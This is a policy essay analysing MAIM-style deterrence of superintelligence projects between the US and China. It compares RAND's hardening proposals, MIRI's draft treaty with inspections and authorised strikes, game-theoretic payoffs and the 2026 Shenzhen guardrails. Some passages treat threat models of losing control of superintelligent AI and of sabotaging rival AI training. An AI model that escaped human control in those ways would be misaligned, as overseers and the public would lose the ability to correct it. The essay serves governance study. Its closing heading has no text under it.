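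Mazarr wants each side to be confident about what the other is doing, but he also wants to hide and disperse American infrastructure. If China did the same, American intelligence would get worse when his plan needs it to improve. The two countries might ease this problem by disclosing the number and purpose of their sites while keeping secret how to disable them, but they would need detailed negotiations to agree on what to disclose.

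Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, helps explain why the pledges need hardened data centers behind them. It begins with a single-round game between the United States and China. Both would enjoy the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both commit sabotage. This outcome is close to descriptive MAIM without the restraint. A promise not to sabotage doesn't change the outcome, because each side would still do better by breaking it.

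Resilience can remove a state's incentive to sabotage a rival's data centers. Suppose a state gains 30 from successful sabotage but loses 10 from any attempt, successful or not. If it expects to succeed 60% of the time, it gains 8 on average by breaking a promise not to attack. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 20%, it loses 4 on average, so keeping the promise is in its interest. Mazarr's pledge of restraint is therefore more believable when both sides have hardened their data centers enough to remove the expected gain from sabotage.

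Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout, published in April 2026, has a similar logic but a more military emphasis. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, so that nobody has to fire at the first warning. AGI Rideout proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can survive a rival's breakthrough, whereas MAIM aims to prevent one. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster however the technology develops and leave later leaders as many options as possible.

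That works only if the breakthrough is survivable. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, gives one reason to think it might be. Jackson is concerned with accidents and misuse rather than attacks on data centers, and argues that a country's success depends on the benefits it gets from AI minus the damage AI causes. Suppose the winner of the race gains 100 a year but loses 40 to such damage, while a more careful country starts two years later, gains 100 a year and loses only 15. The latecomer overtakes the winner in total net benefits after about seven years. A government that believed this would have less reason to panic about coming second, unless the winner could use those seven years to disarm it.

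### A shield or a submarine

Hendrycks and colleagues regard a fortified AI project as provocative, while the RAND analysts regard fortification as stabilizing. Both cite the Cold War, when the superpowers hid missiles in submarines but left their cities exposed.

Mazarr compares AI infrastructure to nuclear-armed submarines. He thinks the nuclear peace rested on the futility of first strikes, so he would preserve the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools to ensure that nobody could expect to get away with an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare protecting a project that might produce superintelligence to building a missile shield, because protection would let the project's owner seek dominance without fear of the consequences.

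The right comparison depends on what the protected computers are for. Submarines were reassuring because their missiles were useful mainly for retaliation. Data centers that run air defenses, protect the power grid or find software flaws are similar, since destroying them would leave a country open to attack. But protecting a data center that runs a recursion guarantees its owner a growing advantage, and the owner doesn't need the data center for retaliation, because both countries already have nuclear weapons.

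The same chips can support air defense and AI research. A government could truthfully say it was burying a data center to protect its air defenses, then start a recursion there two years later. Mazarr's comparison is therefore strongest for small, dispersed sites that are useful for defense but have too few chips for a frightening research effort, and weakest for the largest clusters, which developers would most like to protect.

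### Moving the largest cluster underground

If the United States started moving its largest cluster underground, Chinese satellites would see the excavation long before it was finished. Schmidt, in The Singju Post, put a gigawatt of capacity at roughly $50 billion and said that a standard new data center uses about 400 megawatts and is half a mile long and 500 feet wide. If the cluster drew one gigawatt, it would fill two and a half such buildings, or about 75 acres. Most of the space in each building is used to move air past hot equipment, so the bunker would also need large cooling works on the surface.

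Under MAIM, China should object at once and threaten sabotage while it still can. The earlier example can show when an early attack would make sense. In it, China's position is worth 50 to its leaders today and 10 if the United States gets superintelligence, and any attack reduces their payoff by 15. Suppose sabotage has a 70% chance of stopping the project while the cluster is exposed and a 20% chance once it is underground.

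| | No risk of war | 10% risk that an attack leads to war |
|---|---|---|
| Value to China of attacking an exposed cluster when a recursion begins | 23 | 10.7 |
| Value to China of attacking a buried cluster when a recursion begins | 3 | −7.3 |
| Value to China of doing nothing when a recursion begins | 10 | 10 |
| Expected chance of a recursion that would justify attacking before the bunker is finished | above 54% | above 98% |

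The first column supports Hendrycks and colleagues. If the cluster stays exposed, China can wait, because sabotage will still be worthwhile when a recursion begins. Burying the cluster removes the option of waiting, so China should attack during construction if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to use the bunker for a recursion.

The second column, which uses the earlier value of −100 for war, supports RAND. With a 10% risk of war, China would have to be almost certain of a recursion before an early attack made sense, so construction can probably go ahead. But at that risk China would also gain almost nothing by attacking the exposed cluster (10.7 against 10), so MAIM's threat was barely credible even without a bunker. A bunker therefore provokes an attack mainly in cases where MAIM would have worked without it.

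Reassurance matters more in the first column. If the United States could lower China's estimate of the probability of a recursion from 60% to 40%, the bunker would no longer justify an attack. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States might promise not to attack Chinese clusters, explain the purpose of the site and perhaps let China observe the work. Under the harden-and-conceal strategy, it would do the opposite, and China's estimate would probably rise.

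Rivals' reactions to hardening also depend on when it happens. A state that hardened its infrastructure years before anyone expected a recursion would give its rivals little reason to attack, but one that starts after its labs report that AI has doubled the pace of their research will look as though it is preparing for a recursion. In this respect, RAND's advice was easier to follow in 2025 than it is at the end of 2026.

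The bunker might also protect less than either side expects. It would still depend on power lines, cooling equipment and fiber-optic cables that come to the surface, and China could attack those instead. That makes the bunker less useful to the United States but also less frightening to China. A bunker in Texas also wouldn't protect the Taiwanese factories that make the chips, so China could go after the supply of new ones. Ferguson suggests that China might assert a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would challenge the United States over control of the island without an invasion or a blockade.

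If China were building the underground site, MAIM says the United States should threaten to sabotage it before it is finished. Under Mazarr's proposal, the United States should keep its promise not to attack and rely on its own resilience and investment. Both positions apply the same rule to both countries. A hawk who wants to harden American clusters and treat Chinese bunkers as targets must explain why Beijing would tolerate the American clusters while expecting attacks on its own. American superiority might force it to, but only until Chinese leaders decided that waiting was too dangerous.

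## How cooperation advocates criticized and reused the idea

Hawks objected to leaving American projects exposed to China, which concerned cooperation advocates less. Most cooperation advocates who wrote about MAIM agreed that governments would threaten each other over superintelligence, but doubted that threats alone would keep anyone safe. Several researchers at MIRI borrowed the threat of sabotage from MAIM and proposed using it to enforce a treaty.

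### From threats to inspections

Cooperation advocates have one strong reason to like MAIM: the prediction that it will lead to agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". In their argument, two governments can each watch and damage the other's AI projects. Both would prefer this to an all-out race that each treats as a national emergency, but both also worry that the other will misread what it sees and attack. Inspections would reduce that danger and allow the two governments to agree on limits, which they could enforce with the means of sabotage they already had.

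Delaney also argues that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown, because attacking the United States while racing ahead itself would invite escalation.

The main objection to this account is that it is circular, as Abecassis pointed out in MIRI's critique. The threat is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a government may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A rival that understands this can refuse the inspectors and continue its work.

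The circularity is less of a problem in practice because spies already provide some information. If American AI is an open book, as Hendrycks told Frazier, China can already threaten American projects without inspectors. The United States probably knows less about Chinese companies, so it would have more trouble making the threat that is supposed to open them to inspection. China might therefore be able to demand inspections while the United States could not.

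Besides the blackmail that Abecassis considers, governments could get around the problem by making refusal of an inspection the red line, since a refusal is easy to observe. There is a precedent in Iraq, where the United Nations sent inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the destruction of weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's failure to cooperate eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998. But Iraq had lost a war and had no nuclear weapons, so bombing it was much less dangerous than bombing China or the United States would be.

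A refusal would also be useful evidence, though not conclusive. In the earlier example, 10 of the 200 suspect projects are real bids for superintelligence. Suppose all 10 refuse inspection, and so do 19 of the 190 harmless projects, because they have military secrets to protect. Then only 10 of the 29 refusals, or about 34%, come from real bids, hardly better than the 32% of spies' alarms that were true. But if false alarms are no more common among projects that refuse, a project that both refuses inspection and sets off an alarm is a real bid about 83% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, since a harmless but secretive military site is likely to do both.

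### An earlier line

Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, threatening a response when a country builds advanced chip factories or concentrates large amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky proposed the same for computing clusters in 2023. Nobody can currently develop frontier AI without such facilities, so this line would prevent advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM lets countries keep developing it until they are about to start a recursion. Abecassis accepts that his proposal would delay some of AI's benefits.

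Chip production is fairly easy to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory. China's own supply chain is growing, which will make monitoring harder.

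Countries lose more by respecting a red line set early in AI development. A country that gives up large computing clusters loses much of its ordinary AI business as well as the chance of an intelligence recursion, so deterring it from building them takes a stronger threat.

Abecassis also asks why governments, apart from imposing export controls, aren't already threatening or sabotaging each other to stop AI progress, and he leaves the question for later research. The most likely answer is that they aren't frightened enough. This is a problem for his proposal because chip plants and clusters are easiest to control before anyone has built the dangerous system, when leaders have only forecasts to go on. A president would find it very hard to threaten war over a data center used to answer customers' questions. Leaders who believed the forecasts might find it easier to agree on limits with their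 rivals, and MIRI's later work moves toward such agreements.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 shows how early the line might have to be drawn. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold that regulators have used. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and even at full speed they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

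Limits on hardware would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without being monitored. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for American and Chinese officials to interview many of them. They admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might still escape notice. Moving the line back to hardware therefore makes the first violation easier to detect, but it adds a second line, around research, and satellites can't detect violations of that one.

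AI progress since then has made the plan harder to carry out. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research just by running, so inspectors could focus on whether anyone was training a new one. By late 2026, AI had roughly doubled the pace of model improvement at Anthropic. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

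### Sabotage and an agreed halt compared

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two other MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), had compared a standoff like MAIM with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favor a Halt, in which countries jointly stop dangerous development. To prepare for it, governments would build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop whenever they decided to. In a US National Project, the US government races to control AI worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the situation in 2025, with companies in charge and little regulation. Threat of Sabotage is their name for a standoff like MAIM, in which rivals keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects.

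| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high because the standoff holds only while each country can detect and disrupt a rival's dangerous project before the rival finishes it. Both abilities are probably strong while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they could weaken. Sabotage may also get harder over time, because each attack reveals a weakness the victim can repair, and the attacker could eventually run out of methods.

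Cooperation advocates have a separate concern about loss of control, which would remain even if the standoff worked. If the United States and China convinced each other that neither wanted to dominate, both might still hurry toward superintelligence for economic reasons, and either might build a system that nobody could control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of losing control to provoke sabotage too, but it would not do so if both governments underestimated the danger. An agreed halt doesn't depend on each government being alarmed by the other's project, although both have to take the danger seriously enough to sign.

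Barnett and Scher call all three alternatives to the Halt "reckless and dangerous". Their ratings are their own judgment, and the comparison favors the Halt because it assumes that a halt would work but a standoff might not. They list difficulty of implementation among the Halt's drawbacks, but their low rating for its risk of war barely accounts for the possibility that a major country breaks the agreement and the others have to stop it. If a halt had an even chance of collapsing into a standoff, it would carry about half the standoff's risk of war, which is an improvement but still not a low risk.

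They also think a standoff could develop into a halt, and on this they partly agree with Hendrycks and Khoja. Countries could gain time to react by dismantling data centers and chip plants, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could delete AI systems able to automate research, though it would be hard to prove that no copies survived. They could promise early on not to put data centers in bunkers or submarines. If they watched each other closely enough and kept the ability to stop each other's projects, they would have something close to an Off Switch. But most of these steps would have to be negotiated, and the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to negotiate without settling any of the terms. If a country were caught cheating on an agreement, both sides could also return to sabotage.

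### Force in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Barnett, Scher, Abecassis and a colleague describes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. Scher and colleagues explain why such a halt must be backed by force. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years.

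The draft treats force as a last resort. A government that suspects a violation first asks for an explanation. The suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. An executive council can then call for an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Except in emergencies, members try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anything more drastic. After that, a member with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

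The draft requires these attacks to be necessary and proportionate, and it forbids using them to take territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security allows, the attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews every attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treaties often leave such matters unstated. They wrote the rules down because they regard deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and wanted to make the power to attack harder to misuse.

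The draft also offers a way out of Abecassis's circle. Members accept inspectors when they join and, like the parties to the ABM Treaty, promise not to hide anything from one another's satellites. Unauthorized AI development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner intended, so governments would no longer have to guess whether a Chinese stockpile of chips was for a recursion or for a national cloud service. China could legally run the cloud service at a monitored site, but hiding it would break the agreement. Members also benefit from complying, because only they may own large clusters or buy AI chips.

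A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the ABM Treaty. During that year it would hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even after leaving, it could face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might go further and install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

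The arrangement is weakest between its two founders, where it matters most. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus. China would therefore have to approve any inspection on its territory and, it seems, any finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could still attack on its own evidence and then block a ruling that the attack was unjustified. A serious dispute between the two would look a lot like MAIM, although both governments would have better information and an agreed limit to argue about.

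Force would work more as intended against weaker countries. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Iraq and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear program. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. They also cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. A country that never joined the AI agreement wouldn't have promised to put up with attacks, and might well retaliate.

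### Why racing might defeat itself

Shortly before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued for cooperation in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Supporters of a race conclude from these assumptions that the United States must get there first, but Katzke and Futerman think the same assumptions make the race far too dangerous to enter.

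A rival that understands what superintelligence can do has reason to attack before the United States finishes building it. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the technology, but the argument for racing rests on the premise that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, in which case the race is close and the United States may lose.

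A country that got past this danger would still have to control the system it had built, because a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its own country. Katzke and Futerman think only extremely rapid growth in ability would produce a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with anything slower, and that control is hardest to keep during such growth. Even a controlled system could be used to overthrow the government at home, destroying the democracy the race was meant to protect. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which makes a coup much more likely.

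Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect rivals to attack a project they fear, but they would organize the threats, while Katzke and Futerman would use the shared danger as the basis for a verified agreement. Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the atomic bomb as a warning in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version published in AI Frontiers. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and then entered an arms race that brought it closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

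Katzke and Futerman think agreement is possible because they see an AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, because of the dangers just described, and the one left behind gets 0.

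Let *t* be a country's confidence that its rival is holding back, and *v* the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 10*t*, and racing is worth *vt* + (1 − *t*). The country should hold back if

*t* ≥ 1 / (11 − *v*).

| Value of racing alone (*v*) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

On Katzke and Futerman's figures, a country needs only 11% confidence that its rival will cooperate, so even poor verification would be enough, and mistakes by spies and inspectors become much less of a worry. But the result depends almost entirely on the value assigned to racing while the rival holds back. A hawk who trusts American engineers to keep control, and doubts that China would attack, might put that value at 12, which turns the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma. Hawks and cooperation advocates disagree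 about this value, and game theory can't settle the disagreement because the value is an input to the model.

Katzke and Futerman recognize that a government may race even when it fears the result. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision, without anyone in Washington having to put humanity's interests above America's.

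Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar but more guarded conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. According to a summary of their model in *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, racing is not always the dominant strategy, and a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. Roussel and colleagues treat whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

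Verification can also endanger the country under inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often creates this danger. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman concede that this describes AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out, because it would need the very largest data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2024, because AI companies now use the same kinds of models and chips to serve customers and to speed up their own research. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside ordinary commercial work.

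### Doing without threats

Few of the cooperation advocates who have written about MAIM reject threats altogether. Barnett and Scher refuse to endorse a standoff based on sabotage, but they helped write a treaty that allows airstrikes. Katzke and Futerman come closer to rejecting force. After discussing Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centers, they conclude that an agreement probably wouldn't need armed enforcement, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter leaders who understood how dangerous a race was. This still relies on fear of an attack, although nobody has to announce the threat or prepare to carry it out. Among MAIM's critics, Mazarr offers the clearest alternative to threats, a proposed pledge not to attack, but he supports it more for the sake of stability than to bring about a halt.

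In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States should improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem intent on. They find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way in the other country, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

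They also point out that disbelief in superintelligence increases one risk and reduces another. Leaders who dismiss it as science fiction will neglect the danger of losing control, but they are also less likely to start a preventive war over it. This is a problem for treaty advocates, because persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously gives those leaders a reason to attack as well as to sign. It is also a reason to have inspections and limits ready before leaders become frightened.

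One advantage of American restraint without threats is that Washington can begin it alone. But it doesn't resolve how to respond to a country that races to build superintelligence anyway, and hawks are unlikely to give up an American lead without an answer to that problem.

### A threat with and without an agreement

MIRI's draft agreement uses the threat of force to enforce its limits on chips. Suppose a country that has signed it secretly assembles 1,000 H100s, more than sixty times the limit for an unmonitored site. Other members don't have to show what the chips are for. They can demand an explanation and an inspection, then impose sanctions, and finally seize or destroy the chips. The country can stop this process at any stage by surrendering them.

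Under Threat of Sabotage, the same cluster breaks no rule, because the threat takes the place of an agreement. A rival that discovers the cluster has to guess whether it is part of a bid for superintelligence, and might respond by secretly corrupting a training run. The owner may not notice the attack or know which activity provoked it. Even if the owner works this out and shuts the cluster down, nobody has promised that the sabotage will stop.

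An agreement also allows a weaker threat to deter cheating. Suppose a country would gain 12 by racing alone and nothing if others stopped it. If an agreement makes holding back worth 10, others need to stop a cheater only a little more than one time in six to deter cheating. Without an agreement, constant suspicion might reduce the value of holding back to 4, and others would have to stop the country more than two times in three. These numbers are invented, and if the prize were very large, almost no enforcement would be enough. For smaller prizes, though, the inspections, access to chips and promises not to attack would provide much of the incentive to hold back that, under MAIM, comes from the threat of sabotage.

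## Whether the two camps moved closer

MIRI's draft treaty would let governments bomb a data center, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections. Each plan contains something usually associated with the other camp, but this overlap doesn't show that the divide has narrowed. Before anyone proposed MAIM, some cooperation advocates were already willing to use force, and many hawks already feared losing control of AI.

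If the divide had narrowed, China hawks and cooperation advocates would agree on what the danger is and what causes it. They would also support some of the same policies for compatible reasons. Chip tracking doesn't meet this standard, because cooperation advocates want it to support inspections and hawks want it to keep chips out of China. Finally, some people would have changed their position because of MAIM. Only such changes would show that MAIM had narrowed the divide, because the camps could have shared some fears and policies before it was proposed.

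### The danger as each camp describes it

Much of the description the two camps share is older than MAIM. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of hawkish essays. One of them, "The Free World Must Prevail," says superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon people have ever developed, and that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world and control their own populations completely. The essay also warns that the risks are greatest in a tight race.

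A cooperation advocate could agree with nearly all of Aschenbrenner's argument and still reject his remedy, a longer American lead. He argues that every month of lead matters for safety, and that China could become competitive unless American labs greatly improve their security. Under MAIM, however, a rival might attack the leader, so a longer lead could bring risk as well as benefit.

Several people outside the cooperation camp now take the possibility of preventive action seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a country facing a rival's superintelligence might consider such action, up to war, because it might not get another chance. Ferguson and Stokes have also written about preemption. MAIM helped make the idea familiar, but Katzke and Futerman had used it to argue against racing before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared.

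The camps largely agree on what could go wrong: one state could dominate the others, people could lose control of the AI, or fear could start a war. But hawks still see an American lead mainly as protection, while cooperation advocates see it mainly as provocation.

### Policies that suit both camps

Delaney ends his review of the MAIM debate with separate recommendations for people who prefer MAIM to an American race and for people who prefer the race. He also lists recommendations that should suit both groups.

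| For supporters of MAIM | For supporters of an American race | For both |
|---|---|---|
| Build data centers in remote places | Harden data centers and spread training over many sites | Research ways to verify agreements |
| Don't aim for security that could keep out a superpower | Commit to severe retaliation for sabotage | Research alignment and robustness |
| Make China more worried about racing | Convince China that the United States won't crush it | Make the US government more aware of AI risks, so that it monitors and regulates AI research at home |
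| Draw up war plans for halting a rival's project | | |

The first two columns conflict less than they seem to. Hawks lose little if developers build in the desert, and Stokes already wants American agencies to prepare for a Chinese project. Washington could also warn China about losing control of AI while promising not to use AI to dominate it. The economics blogger Noah Smith wants such a warning, and in the subtitle of *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) he calls for making both skeptics and China "properly scared". But Chinese officials who became more afraid of superintelligence might also become more afraid of an American one.

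The two camps' positions are incompatible on security and retaliation. The United States can't leave its labs open to Chinese spies and also shut them out, or tolerate limited sabotage while promising severe retaliation for it. These are the main issues in mutual vulnerability, so the camps could agree on most items in the table and still disagree about MAIM.

Verification research is the easiest item for both camps to support, because funding it commits nobody to an agreement. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that a RAND strategy for securing American advantage also calls for technology to verify possible agreements. Suppose a verified agreement would be worth 100 to anyone who came to want one, and research would raise the chance of having the verification methods ready from 30% to 60%. A cooperation advocate who is 80% sure of wanting an agreement should value the research at 24,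 and a hawk who puts the chance at 10% should value it at 3. If the research costs 1, both should pay for it, even though they disagree about whether the country will need a treaty.

Both camps can support alignment research too, but it could later divide them. Delaney recommends it because it would shorten the pause that safety requires. In the earlier example, where a future shared with China was worth 80% of an American-led one, a slowdown was worth 0.64 and a race 0.5. If research raised the chance of solving alignment to 85% for the slowdown and 70% for the race, the slowdown would be worth 0.68 and the race 0.7, so someone who had favored the slowdown would now narrowly prefer to race.

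Government awareness is the least certain of the shared items, because officials who take AI more seriously may decide to regulate it or to try to win the race. Amodei wants both binding rules on American companies and a lead over China. President Trump also wants the lead, but he warned in November that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

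Delaney describes many of the items in the last column as conventional AI safety goals that are desirable whatever one thinks of MAIM. The camps do overlap here, but they could have supported all three policies even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

### Who changed their mind

The people most likely to have changed position are at MIRI. Abecassis examined MAIM in detail in April 2025, and by November he and his colleagues were describing deterrence as core to their proposed agreement. But in 2023 Yudkowsky had already proposed using force to uphold a halt. MAIM may have encouraged his colleagues to write rules for such attacks, but it didn't introduce them to the idea.

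Schmidt and Wang, who co-wrote the proposal, said much the same things in public before and after the paper appeared, so they aren't good examples of the two camps moving closer either.

The 25% estimate in Delaney's review is roughly the view he had already expressed with Wildeford. In the review, he thanks both Khoja, who defends MAIM, and Abecassis, who criticizes it, for helpful discussion. MAIM gave people from different camps a specific plan to argue about, which led to better-defined red lines and several rival plans.

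None of these people has clearly switched camps. But they are only some of the most visible participants, and an intelligence official who changed their mind in private would probably not write about it publicly.

### The guardrails agreed in Shenzhen

The U.S. and Chinese governments moved faster than the essayists in late 2026. On September 24, before a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But by September 26 the two governments had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

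The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading, because neither government's statement limits them to AI that is vastly better than humans. The White House used the name because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement called the talks an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both statements.

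Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the hour-long meeting covered trade, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day, according to jacquesthibs, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

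Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said neither the United States nor China should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

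This agreement relies on trust. In these accounts, neither leader offered inspections, threatened a response to violations or accepted a limit on AI development. A lab could complete a full recursion without breaking Bessent's rule, as long as nobody let the resulting AI start a military operation on its own.

Hawks also had to give up very little. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

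MAIM also can't have inspired the idea of human control. In November 2024, four months before Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi appear to have extended this principle to other military decisions.

Nuclear diplomacy in Shenzhen gave little reason to expect inspections soon. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no arms control negotiations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently refused three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China could object to equal limits on AI chips for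 a similar reason.

### Nuclear-style safeguards for AI

In September, two security experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed more detailed rules. Both took part in a US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their recommendations.

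Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together. Otherwise, both could accept the phrase but allow their machines different degrees of autonomy.

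These red lines restrict what an AI system may do, while MAIM's red line restricts the development of more capable AI. Under Sisson's rule, a human could still order the sabotage of a rival's recursion. Jiang's protections might interfere more with MAIM. Hendrycks suggested that a state could disable a data center by cutting its power, which might violate a rule against attacking energy infrastructure. The two countries could make an exception for power plants that serve only data centers, but they would have to say openly that sabotaging an AI project is sometimes acceptable.

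Jiang's military hotline fits MAIM better. If an American defensive program responded automatically to suspicious activity on its network, China might mistake the response for a deliberate attack. American officials could use the hotline to explain, before China retaliated, that the action was accidental or unauthorized, or that they were still investigating it.

But calls help only if someone answers them, and Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, said in War on the Rocks that officials below the top leadership can't respond until their superiors settle on a position, which may take days or longer. That delay would be tolerable during a recursion that lasted a year, but far too long for automated cyberattacks that left leaders minutes to decide. It could also make China miss the 36-hour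 deadline in MIRI's draft agreement.

The safeguards rely mainly on communication and promises, with no stated penalty for violations. Neither government had publicly endorsed them by mid-September, although the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel the following week. AsiaOne's account does not mention MAIM. The safeguards probably resemble MAIM because both used nuclear arms control as a model, and the dialogue behind the safeguards began more than five years before *Superintelligence Strategy*.

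China is somewhat better organized to negotiate rules like these than it was in 2022, when Schmidt complained that neither government had anyone ready to do so. Its Foreign Ministry has made AI a formal part of its arms control department's work. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI, and no single office handles it as an arms control matter.

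### Restraint by companies and Britain's compact

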